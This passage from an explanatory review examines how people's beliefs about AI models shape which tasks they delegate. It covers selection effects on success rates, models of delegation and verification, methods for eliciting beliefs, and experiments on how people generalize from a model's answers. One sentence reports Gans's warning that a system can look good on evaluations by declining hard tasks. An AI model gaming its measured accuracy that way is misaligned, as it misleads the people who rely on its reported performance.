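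After trying both models, the user correctly concludes that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. When she sees Model 2 solve multivariable problems, she concludes that it can do all of mathematics, since students normally learn single-variable calculus first. This is human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for a model. She therefore gives Model 2 all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right (67%). A fixed test of all 300 questions would have ranked the models the other way, with 33% for Model 1 and 67% for Model 2.

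The ranking can reverse even if the user's beliefs about both models are accurate, because her belief about Model 2 may be less detailed. Suppose she knows that Model 2 gets two thirds of mathematics questions right, but doesn't know which ones. She gives it a 67% chance of answering each question correctly. If her deployment threshold is 50%, she gives it all 300 questions, and it scores 67%, as she expected. Model 1 still scores 100%, because she knows exactly which questions it can answer.

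Some evidence suggests that people ask for more when models improve. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor, a coding tool. The study ran from July 2025 to March 2026, a period in which two much stronger coding models came out, and found that better AI led to greater demand for AI. That fits the user's move from arithmetic to all of mathematics, but it doesn't show whether success rates fell.

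### Capability and selection

The fall from 100% to 67% combines two changes, because the user has a different model and asks it different questions. We can separate their effects by scoring each model on both sets of questions.

| | Arithmetic only | All 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Model 2 | 100% | 67% |

The capability part is the effect of changing the model while keeping the inputs the same, and the selection part is the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the model the same. The size of each part depends on which change we make first.

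If we first replace Model 1 with Model 2 on the arithmetic questions, the score stays at 100%. Adding the calculus questions then lowers it to 67%. In this calculation, capability contributes 0 points and selection contributes −33.

If we first give Model 1 all 300 questions, its score falls from 100% to 33%. Replacing it with Model 2 then raises the score to 67%. In this order, selection contributes −67 points and capability contributes +33.

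In symbols, write h₁ and h₂ for the two models' input distributions and t₁ and t₂ for their scores on each question. The total change, Σh₂t₂ − Σh₁t₁, equals both

Σh₁(t₂ − t₁) + Σ(h₂ − h₁)t₂

and

Σh₂(t₂ − t₁) + Σ(h₂ − h₁)t₁

In each line, the capability part comes first and the selection part second. If Model 2 dominates Model 1, t₂ − t₁ is never negative, so the capability part is never negative either, and any reversal must come from the selection part.

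Economists face the same ambiguity with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which they use to explain differences between groups, for example to estimate how much of a pay gap comes from differences in education. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the two versions differ by an interaction term, the joint effect of both changes. Each version assigns this term to a different factor. In the calculus example, the term is Σ(h₂ − h₁)(t₂ − t₁), or 33 points. It arises because Model 2's extra ability is in multivariable calculus, which the user asks only Model 2 about.

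Averaging the two versions would give +17 points for capability and −50 for selection. But *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that an average can hide a disagreement about the direction of an effect. Suppose instead that the user gives Model 1 equal numbers of arithmetic and single-variable questions, and Model 2 only multivariable ones. The score rises from 50% to 100%. With Model 1's inputs held fixed, capability contributes 0 and selection +50. With Model 2's inputs held fixed, capability contributes +100 and selection −50. The average selection effect is zero, even though changing the inputs lowers Model 1's score by 50 points and raises Model 2's by 50.

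Which version of the capability effect to use depends on the question being asked. In the original example, a user who wants Model 2 only for arithmetic should look at the effect on arithmetic, which is 0. If she already gives Model 2 all 300 questions and is considering a cheaper replacement, she should look at the effect on all 300, because she would lose 33 points by going back to Model 1.

### Accuracy and benefit

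Model 2's success rate is lower, but it gives the user 200 right answers and Model 1 gives her only 100. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm its 100 wrong answers do. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and a question she doesn't hand over is worth nothing. Model 1 is then worth 100 and Model 2 is worth

200 − 100c

The two models are worth the same when c is 1. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, Model 2 is worth 150 and is the better choice. If a wrong answer does one and a half times as much harm, Model 2 is worth only 50. When c is above 2, she would be better off using no model than using Model 2 in this way.

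In practice, questions that she keeps are usually worth something, because she can try to answer them herself. Suppose she would get a proportion w of the calculus questions right, and her mistakes are as costly as the model's. With Model 1 doing the arithmetic, the total value is

100 + 200 · [w − c(1 − w)]

Model 2 is still worth 200 − 100c. The two are equal when w = 50%, whatever c is. Model 2 gets half of the calculus questions right, so she should keep them if she would do better than that and hand them over if she would do worse.

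If answering a question herself takes effort she values at e, the break-even point rises to 50% + e/(1 + c). With c = 1 and e = 0.2, she should hand over the calculus questions unless she would get more than 60% of them right.

Average success on chosen inputs doesn't account for any of this. Vafa and colleagues use a measure that does weight errors, and GPT-4 falls from the best of eight models to the worst as that weight increases.

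### When performance is uneven

Language models are often excellent at one task and poor at a similar-looking one. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyzes what this unevenness means for people deciding when to use a model.

In Gans's theory, tasks lie along a line. Correct answers change randomly from one task to the next, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may have very different answers. The AI model knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. If a task is at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and distance b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

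σ² = ab/(a + b)

The variance of the model's error, σ², is zero at a known point and largest midway between two known points. Using the model on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q, and not using it is worth 0, where q is high when errors do little harm and low when they do a lot.

Users encounter long gaps disproportionately often because long gaps cover more ground. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so someone crossing it experiences an average span of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the average gap a user experiences is twice the ordinary average. The average error on a user's tasks is then 1/(3λ), while a benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give 1/(6λ).

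A user's gain from the model depends on what she knows about its errors. A "blind" user knows only the average error, so she uses the model for everything if q is at least 1/(3λ) and otherwise for nothing. A "calibrated" user knows the expected error on each task and uses the model only where it is worthwhile.

When λ = 1 and q = 1/4, using the model for every task would lose 0.33 per task, so a blind user refuses it. The benchmark would suggest a gain of 0.33, so a manager relying on it might impose the model on workers who lose by using it blindly. A calibrated user would use the model for about half of her tasks and gain an average of 0.26 per task across all her tasks.

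Now suppose a new model adds as many known points as the old one had, doubling λ to 2. Extra points never increase the error on any task, so the new model is at least as good everywhere, as under dominance. The user was calibrated about the old model but knows only the new one's average error. That average is low enough that she uses the new model for every task. By Gans's formulas, the average error on the tasks she hands over rises from 0.12 to 0.17. Her gain per task also rises, from 0.26 to 0.33, because she uses the new model for twice as many tasks.

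The gain disappears if errors become 50% more harmful, which lowers q to 1/6. Using the new model for everything is then worth nothing, while using the old one selectively is still worth 0.18 per task. As in the calculus example, whether a lower success rate is worth accepting depends on how harmful errors are.

Users get no evidence about tasks they never give the model, so they can also miss a new version's improvements on those tasks. Gans calls this an abstention trap.

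Gans divides the gain from an upgrade into the improvement on tasks a user already delegated and the value of changes in what she delegates. This is the capability and selection split that holds the old inputs fixed, but it measures benefit instead of accuracy. In the calculus example, the first part is 0 and the second is 100 − 100c. Gans also recommends that evaluations report both the value of using a model and the share of tasks people use it for, since a system can otherwise look good by declining hard tasks.

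The theory isn't based on usage data, and some of its assumptions are generous. It assumes that upgrades introduce no new errors, but real upgrades do. It also assumes that Gans's blind users know the true average error, whereas real users may be wrong about it.

### Delegating on a mistaken estimate

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, allow for that kind of mistake. In their model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she catches an error, she does the task again herself. The probability that a delegated task succeeds is

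p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ · p_w

where p_a is the AI's success rate, p_w is the worker's own, and φ is the probability that she catches an error if there is one. Checking harder raises φ but costs effort.

The worker weighs success against her effort. Her employer cares more about success and less about her effort. Huang and colleagues show that the worker will do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. A small difference in how good she is at checking can move her abruptly from one of these choices to another. Delegation improves results for employers if workers are good at checking, but can make them worse if workers are not, even when every worker acts rationally.

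In their illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to her and failure is worth −6. Suppose she cannot spot the AI's errors, and the effort of doing the task herself lowers her payoff by 1. Doing it by hand is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 to her. Delegating is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so she does it by hand.

If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating becomes worth 3.8, and she switches. The share of successful tasks then falls from 75% to 70%, even though the AI has improved and she knows exactly how good it is. She accepts the lower success rate because delegating saves her effort.

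If the AI stays at 65% but she believes it has reached 70%, she switches just as she would if it had really improved. She expects 3.8 but gets 3.1, less than she had before. The success rate falls to 65%, 5 points lower than it would be after a real improvement.

Underestimating the AI can also leave a worker worse off. Suppose the task takes effort worth 2, so doing it by hand is worth 2.5 to her. Delegating would be worth 3.1, but if she thinks the AI succeeds only 60% of the time, she expects only 2.4 from delegating and does the task herself. Her employer benefits from this mistake because she succeeds more often than the AI. When Huang and colleagues varied workers' beliefs in this way, overestimation increased the range of workers for whom AI made results worse, while underestimation reduced both the losses and the gains.

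Mistaken beliefs can also affect how reliance develops over time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) considers a person who adjusts how much she delegates according to how skilled she thinks the AI is, while her results depend on its actual skill. Overestimating the AI widens the range of her own skill levels at which she delegates more over time, while underestimating it makes her more likely to keep practising on her own.

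Huang and colleagues show how their quantities could be measured, using data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. A diagnosis counted as a success only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help in 15. The two-case drop with AI could easily be due to chance. The clinician also took about a third less time per case with the AI, so even a real loss of accuracy would have to be weighed against the time saved.

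## How can beliefs about a model be measured?

The examples so far have assumed what people believe about a model. To predict what real people will send it, researchers need to know their prior beliefs, how those beliefs change as they see the model's work, and the rule they use to decide what to request based on those beliefs. Suppose the business owner gives a new model a 60% chance of writing an acceptable email, and raises that to 75% after seeing it write some good summaries. She will now start asking the model to write emails if her deployment threshold for them is 70%, but not if it is 90%. A researcher who knew only her prior belief, or only her threshold, could not have predicted what she would do.

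### Stated probabilities

The simplest way to measure people's beliefs about a model is to ask them directly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next item right, both before each task and after seeing each result. Their answers are in the same units as b(x|f), so a researcher can compare them directly with the assistant's success rate.

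The scope of a reply depends on how the question is worded. These participants had not yet seen the next item, so their replies describe a kind of task, such as checking grammar, rather than a particular sentence. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) instead asked about sets of questions. Their 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had got right and how many an AI system, or another person, had got right. An estimate of 9 out of 12 for the AI means that the participant gives it an average 75% chance of answering each question correctly, but doesn't show which three questions they think it missed.

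A low estimate can also mean that the participant thinks the AI is weak or that the questions are hard. Kelly and colleagues separate the two with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same results. They apply it to people's estimates to infer how able people think the AI is and how hard they think the questions are.

People may also report the same probability after their belief has changed. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 answers from their earlier experiment and found that 67.3% of the reports were identical to the one before. Each time, participants had just seen the assistant succeed or fail at the same kind of task. Some may have learned nothing from this. Others may have moved only from 70% to 71% in their own minds and left the slider alone, or may have used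 only round numbers, or been tired. The data cannot distinguish these explanations.

The earlier finding that people adjust their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes is an average over many reports that didn't change and a smaller number that changed a lot, so "half as much" may not describe a typical response. Among the reports that did change, the adjustment was about 95% of the prescribed size. This doesn't prove that people follow Bayes' rule whenever they pay attention, because leaving out every report that didn't change is bound to make the adjustments look larger.

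### Paying for accurate reports

People may answer carelessly if they gain nothing from being accurate, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. Some obvious ways of doing this reward exaggeration. Suppose the owner reports a probability q that the model is right, and wins a prize with probability q if it is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. If she believes the model has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% gives her a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of winning. Reporting 100% gives her an 80% chance, so she does best by claiming to be certain.

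A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which the honest report is the best one. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, introduced a scheme that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Applied to the owner's report, the version that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested would give her these chances of winning:

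1 − (1 − q)² if the model is right

1 − q² if the model is wrong

Here is how she would do with a true belief of 80%:

| Report | Chance of winning if the model is right | Chance of winning if the model is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

For any true belief b, the overall chance is

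1 − b(1 − b) − (q − b)²

She controls only the last term, which is zero when she reports q = b. Because the prize is fixed, the rule works both for people who avoid risk and for people who seek it, as long as they want the highest chance of winning. Older rules that paid varying sums of money worked only for people who were indifferent to risk.

The formula also penalizes small misstatements only weakly. The penalty is the square of the misstatement, so a report that is 10 points off lowers the chance of winning by only 1 percentage point. Danz and colleagues tested whether people still report honestly when the penalty is this small. They told students the probability that the experimenters had picked a red urn rather than a blue one and asked them to report it, so the correct report was known. When students could see their chances of winning for each possible report, many gave false reports,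 which tended towards 50%. Reporting closer to 50% slightly lowers the chance of winning if the likelier urn was picked and raises it by more if the other one was, which may appeal to someone who wants to hedge. When the experimenters withheld these numbers, false reports were less common and had no systematic bias.

The pull of reported confidence towards the middle matters most when mistakes are serious, because people then need high confidence before they hand over a task. Someone who is 95% sure of a model but reports 85% seems to fall short of a 90% threshold, although she would hand over the task.

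Paying participants for accurate reports may not be worthwhile in online studies. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a second paid method with simply asking in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. Participants found both paid methods more demanding. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither made reports more accurate on average, and the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors. The evidence is mixed, though, because Danz and colleagues cite older studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones.

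Any such payment also requires someone to decide whether the model succeeded. That is easy for a multiple-choice question, but for a delicate email the researcher would have to appoint a judge, and participants would then be predicting the judge's opinion as well as the model's work.

### Bids and choices

Researchers can also infer beliefs from how much people will pay to use a model. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The bidding followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, also the basis of the second paid method in the online comparison. A computer draws a random price, and participants who bid at least that much use the tool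 and pay the drawn price rather than their bid.

The bid therefore decides whether she buys but not how much she pays, so her best bid is what the chance is worth to her. Suppose the reward is $0.50 and she thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, so using it is worth $0.30 on average. If she bids $0.40 and the price is $0.35, she pays 5 cents more than the chance is worth. If she bids $0.20 and the price is $0.25, she misses a gain of 5 cents. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, bids the reward times the probability of success she believes in. A bid of $0.25 for a chance at $0.50 therefore implies a belief of about 50%.

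Most people are not exactly risk-neutral, and a cautious person will bid less than a risk-neutral person with the same belief. Participants in this study also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own prompting or reluctance to make the effort. Anthis and colleagues asked separately how difficult each diagram seemed. The possible answers included that the tool could draw it but the participant couldn't work out the prompt, and that no prompt would be enough. These answers can help separate doubts about the tool from doubts about oneself. For predicting use, though, a person's combined belief about the tool and their own prompting may be more relevant, since people usually write their own prompts outside the laboratory too.

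A decision to delegate, which Biswas and colleagues recorded on every item, is closer still to what h(x|f) describes. But a single choice shows only whether the person's belief is above or below their threshold for delegating, so it is informative only if the researcher knows that threshold. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the threshold was 80%, so a worker who accepted the assistant's recommendation presumably believed it had at least an 80% chance of being right, if she cared only about the money. The researcher could narrow the range by raising the penalty for errors until the threshold was 90%. If the worker then refused, her belief would lie between 80% and 90%.

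If researchers have both people's reported beliefs and their choices, they can estimate the rule that connects the two. In Biswas and colleagues' data, among people with equal confidence in themselves, the odds of delegating were about 1.2 times as high when the reported belief was 10 points higher. This slope is gradual, but each person could still have a sharp threshold, because a group whose thresholds differ would also show a gradual slope.

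### General ratings

Many researchers ask people for an overall impression. Morabito and colleagues, for example, collected ratings of intelligence. Biswas and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that they trusted the system and could rely on it. Anthis and colleagues included broader statements, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings are quick to collect and work for tasks with no right answer.

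General ratings don't show which inputs people trust a model with. The owner and a colleague might both rate a model 5 out of 7, but if she trusts it only with notes and he trusts it only with emails, they will give it entirely different work. General ratings can also give different results from bids. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams reduced people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones did, but did not reduce bids significantly more.

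### How firmly people hold a belief

Two people can give the same probability but react very differently to the next answer, perhaps because one has used the model for months and the other is guessing. To find out how firmly participants held their beliefs, Biswas and colleagues asked for two counterfactual priors before each task. Participants imagined that the assistant's next answer was correct and stated what they would then believe about the one after it, then did the same for an incorrect answer.

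A standard way to interpret the replies is to treat a prior belief as a record of imaginary earlier observations. Let n₀ be the number of these observations and b₀ the proportion that were successes. One more success or failure then gives

after a success: (n₀b₀ + 1) / (n₀ + 1)

after a failure: n₀b₀ / (n₀ + 1)

Statisticians call this a Beta prior. The two results differ by 1/(n₀ + 1), so a researcher can find n₀ by dividing 1 by this difference and subtracting 1.

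Suppose the owner thinks the model has a 60% chance of writing an acceptable email. She says she would raise this to 64% after seeing a good email and lower it to 54% after seeing a bad one. The two revised estimates differ by 10 percentage points, or 0.1, so n₀ is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. She holds her belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine emails, of which 5.4 were good. One more good email gives 6.4/10, or 64%, and one more bad one gives 5.4/10, or 54%.

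The number of imaginary observations can affect whether evidence changes what she does. Suppose the model then writes ten emails, and nine are good. With n₀ = 9, her belief should rise from 60% to (5.4 + 9)/19, or 76%. A person who was only guessing, with n₀ = 1, would go from 60% to 87%, and a person with n₀ = 99 would reach only 63%. If all three have a threshold of 70%, only the first two will start delegating, even though all three began with the same belief and saw the same emails.

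The method is difficult for respondents. Some say that a failure would raise their belief, and some give the same figure for both cases, which would imply infinitely many earlier observations. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, only 440 of 720 sets of replies gave a usable estimate. The researchers assumed a value of ten observations for another 216 and left the remaining 64 out of the analyses that needed an estimate.

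People may also misjudge how they would react. When Biswas and colleagues used only the replies that passed their strictest checks, participants' beliefs moved about 52% as far as those replies implied. Unreported changes may explain part of this shortfall. If the owner moved only half as far as she had predicted, to 62% or 57%, she would be acting as if she had seen 19 earlier emails instead of nine.

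Counterfactual priors also treat every answer as equally relevant to the next. They work for a series of similar items, but they don't show how much a good summary should raise the owner's opinion of the model's emails. Measuring that effect requires the human generalization function, b(x|x′,f), which is the belief a person holds about input x after seeing how the model answered another input x′.

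### The 2024 survey

Vafa and colleagues measured this function by collecting people's beliefs about pairs of questions from two language model benchmarks. They used all 57 tasks in MMLU, which tests knowledge of subjects from mathematics to law, and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for language models. They left out six BIG-Bench Hard tasks that they thought people would struggle to understand, and any question longer than 750 characters. That left 16,347 questions, each with a single right answer that a computer could check.

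For each pair, a respondent first read question x and stated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question, x′, and could revise the first estimate. The change in belief is

Δ(x|x′,f) = b(x|x′,f) − b(x|f)

The survey did not name the model. This kept the reputations of particular products out of the replies, but the survey therefore cannot show how a model's name or advertising affects what people expect of it.

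The respondents were English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and they had to pass two comprehension checks. Each was paid $2.50 to judge 15 pairs, which took a median of 12 minutes. Some respondents explained their replies. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question", and another that a question was "just math, it should know".

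In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most respondents' beliefs did not change. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, may tell people nothing about its arithmetic. The 16,347 questions form about 267 million ordered pairs, and random sampling would have wasted most of the money on pairs that left beliefs unchanged.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a bandit, a procedure that tries various options and increasingly favours those that have worked. They ran the survey in seven stages and, after each one, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the 10% that BERT rated most likely to do so, and the rest from elsewhere in case its predictions were missing some. Pairs that changed beliefs became more common as the survey went on.

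The seven stages produced 18,480 responses. A final round collected at least eight responses on each of 492 further pairs and recorded whether the majority had changed their belief. Counting each of these pairs once gives the total of 18,972 examples.

### Predicting when beliefs change

Vafa and colleagues then tested how well various models could predict whether seeing the answer to x′ would change people's beliefs about x. The models learned from the 18,480 responses, except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which learned from ten examples. All of them made predictions for the 492 test pairs.

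The measure of success was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs than to a randomly chosen pair that didn't, with ties counting half. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect predictor 1.

| Predictor | Information about each pair | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Whether the model answered x′ correctly | 0.60 |
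| Better baseline | The same, and whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | Numerical representations of both questions | 0.68 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | Both questions, and whether the answer to x′ was correct | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 7B, trained on the survey | Same as BERT | 0.76 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | Same as BERT | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, shown ten examples | Same as BERT | 0.54 |
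| GPT-4, shown ten examples | Same as BERT | 0.64 |

BERT's advantage over the baselines suggests that people's generalizations follow patterns that a computer can learn from the wording of the questions. Whether both questions came from the same task accounts for only part of these patterns. For instance, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to a chemistry question would probably change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism.

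Vafa and colleagues also suggest that some of the information needed to predict people's generalizations is lost as language models get larger. The results are weak evidence for this, because BERT learned from thousands of responses while GPT-4 saw only ten. The two Llama models had the same training data, and the larger one did better. GPT-4's scores were also coarse, because the researchers averaged five yes-or-no answers, which allows only six possible scores and so produces many ties. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix states that the answer to the first question was correct, then asks how confidence should change after seeing an incorrect one. If the prompts used in the study contained the same contradiction, it could have confused models that had only ten examples to learn from. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might help.

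Later work suggests that prompting alone is a poor way to simulate how beliefs change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people in Britain who revised their opinions after reading comments from Reddit. Given a description of each person, the models changed their simulated opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. These opinions were about discussion topics, so the result may not apply to beliefs about what an AI can do.

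Vafa and colleagues next applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs, once as if the model had answered x′ correctly and once as if it had not. On average, BERT predicted a 0.46 probability that a person's belief would change after a wrong answer and a 0.32 probability after a right one. Survey respondents also tended to change their beliefs more often after wrong answers. BERT's averages may be too high for random pairs, because its training sample deliberately included extra pairs that changed beliefs.

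People can respond more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes without being unfair to it, because a failure is more surprising to someone who expects success. Suppose someone believes a model has an 80% chance of success, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier observations. One success should raise the estimate by 2 points, to 82%, and one failure should lower it by 8 points, to 72%. Someone who ignores small changes when filling in a survey might report only the drop.

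### How far the survey can be trusted

The AUC of 0.81 calls for caution, mainly because of how the test pairs were chosen. To balance pairs that did and didn't change beliefs, Vafa and colleagues drew two thirds of them from the 1% that the bandit rated most likely to change beliefs and one third from the 1% it rated least likely. The test excludes the other 98% of pairs, where the answer is less obvious, so the task is easier than predicting random pairs. This selection may also favour BERT over its competitors, because the bandit relied on an earlier version of BERT and the test contains the pairs about which that version was most confident.

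Even at these extremes, BERT was often wrong. The majority's beliefs changed for 43% of the test pairs. Two thirds of the pairs came from the top 1%, so beliefs changed for at most about 65% of those. Accuracy varied greatly by task. The AUC was 1.00 when people generalized from high school psychology questions and 0.08 when they generalized from a reasoning task about penguins, though some of the results for individual tasks rest on as few as five pairs.

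The survey also paid respondents a flat fee, with no reported bonus for accuracy. The online comparison of methods suggests that this may do little harm on average, but its participants were reporting probabilities that the researchers had given them. Vafa and colleagues' respondents had a harder task, because they had to read two exam questions and work out how the answer to one should affect their beliefs about the other. With 48 seconds per pair and no financial reason to take care, some may have repeated their first estimate to save time. Vafa and colleagues would have counted these replies as unchanged beliefs. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, about two thirds of reports stayed the same even though the evidence was directly relevant, so an unchanged reply in the survey doesn't prove that the respondent thought the two questions were unrelated.

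People made each judgement after seeing a single answer, but the business owner will see dozens of summaries before she decides about emails. Vafa and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, Bayes' rule could combine the effects of single answers, but they did not test this. Three wrong answers in a row might lower her opinion more than combining their separate effects would predict.

Combining everyone's responses hides differences between people. A chemist and a lawyer may draw different conclusions from the same chemistry mistake. The test set records only the majority vote on each pair, so if three of eight people changed their belief, it shows no change, although three eighths of users might go on to send the model different questions. Majorities are also more stable than individuals, so BERT's AUC of 0.81 for predicting majorities doesn't mean that it could predict one person's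 reaction equally well.

The exam questions also differ from ordinary requests, such as summarising a meeting or softening an email, because they have one right answer and state everything needed to find it. People may generalize differently between ordinary requests than between exam questions. The prediction task was also limited to whether a belief changed. To know whether the owner will now delegate her emails, we need to know which way her belief moved, how far, and whether it crossed her threshold.

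People's beliefs about language models may have changed since 2024. Vafa and colleagues anticipated this and recommended collecting new examples over time. Nobody seems to have repeated their survey by late 2026, but newer datasets provide some of what it lacks. Data from Biswas and colleagues show how each person's beliefs and delegation choices develop over many answers, though for only three kinds of task. Data from Anthis and colleagues include bids with real money at stake, but only for diagrams.

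In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which option a generative AI would choose in a series of decisions, rather than whether it would answer correctly. In a supplementary experiment, 300 people predicted other people's choices instead, and their average predictions were substantially more accurate than those about the AI. Beliefs about a model's choices could matter when someone asks it for advice on a decision with no right answer, and a survey built on exam questions cannot cover such decisions.

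## How do people generalize from the answers they have seen?

In Vafa and colleagues' survey, most random pairs of questions left people's beliefs unchanged, and a computer could partly predict which pairs would change them. Those results don't explain why some answers change people's minds and others don't, but human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for a model, may explain it. If the business owner assumes this, a mistake in simple addition will lower her opinion of a model far more than a mistake in a complicated tax calculation. Experiments support this explanation when people see a single answer or a baffling mistake, but the evidence is weaker when they see a longer record of answers.

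### Ability and difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, start from how people judge one another. They assume that a person thinks of a solver, human or machine, as having one level of ability within a subject, and of each task as having one level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely with higher ability and less likely with higher difficulty. They also assume that weak solvers fall furthest behind strong ones on hard tasks, and that strong solvers rarely fail easy ones. Success on a hard task is therefore good evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is good evidence of low ability.

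Suppose the owner thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak at arithmetic. A strong model would solve 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak model would solve 75% and 25%. She sees one answer and applies Bayes' rule:

| What she sees | Chance that the model is strong | Chance that it solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 39% |
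| Success on a hard problem | 67% | 42% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 40% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 29% | 32% |

A failure on an easy problem lowers her expectations for hard problems more than a failure on a hard problem does. This is sound reasoning if "easy" means easy for the model. The trouble is that she knows what people find easy and has to guess what the model finds easy. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty she perceives as

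λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They derive this formula by supposing that she has a vague impression of how hard the task is for the AI and combines it with a starting guess based on people. The vaguer the impression, the closer λ is to 1. Someone who knows little about a model should therefore project more than someone who knows it well.

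The theory applies within a subject, which Dreyfuss and Raux suggest is why so few pairs in the 2024 survey changed people's beliefs. People think of ability in maths as closely related to ability in physics, but not to ability in literature.

### The maths experiment

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to a model's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems, from fourth-grade to high-school level, from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, with an average of about 40 adults trying each problem. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, solved 82% of the problems. Its success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each additional percentage point of adults who got a problem wrong, too little to distinguish from zero.

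Participants then tried to solve ten of the problems and estimated the chance that another solver had answered each one correctly. The other solver was ChatGPT for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for another 222. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

Beliefs about ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points for each extra point of human difficulty, from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. People therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Beliefs about other people fell twice as fast, by 0.65 points. This may be because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths, and difficulty makes less difference to a solver who nearly always succeeds, rather than because they thought difficulty mattered less to a machine. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about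 other people, beliefs about other people fell by 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each extra point of human difficulty. Bard was less accurate overall than participants expected ChatGPT to be, but its accuracy fell with difficulty at about the rate they expected. A participant who was guessing about chatbots in general therefore had a reasonable theory, even though it did not fit ChatGPT.

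The experiment also tested how people learn from a single answer. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its right or wrong answer to a different problem, and then estimated again. The second problem was one that people find either very easy or very hard. As the theory predicts, beliefs rose more after a success on a harder problem and fell more after a failure on an easier one. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a typical hard problem raised beliefs by about 13 points more than a success on a typical easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

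Similarity could explain only part of this pattern. People always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was more similar evidence than a success on an easy one. But by the same reasoning, a failure on a hard problem should have lowered beliefs more than a failure on an easy one, and it lowered them less. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may consider both similarity and difficulty. The two tendencies would add up after a success and partly cancel after a failure, which would explain why difficulty mattered less after failures.

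### All-or-nothing adoption

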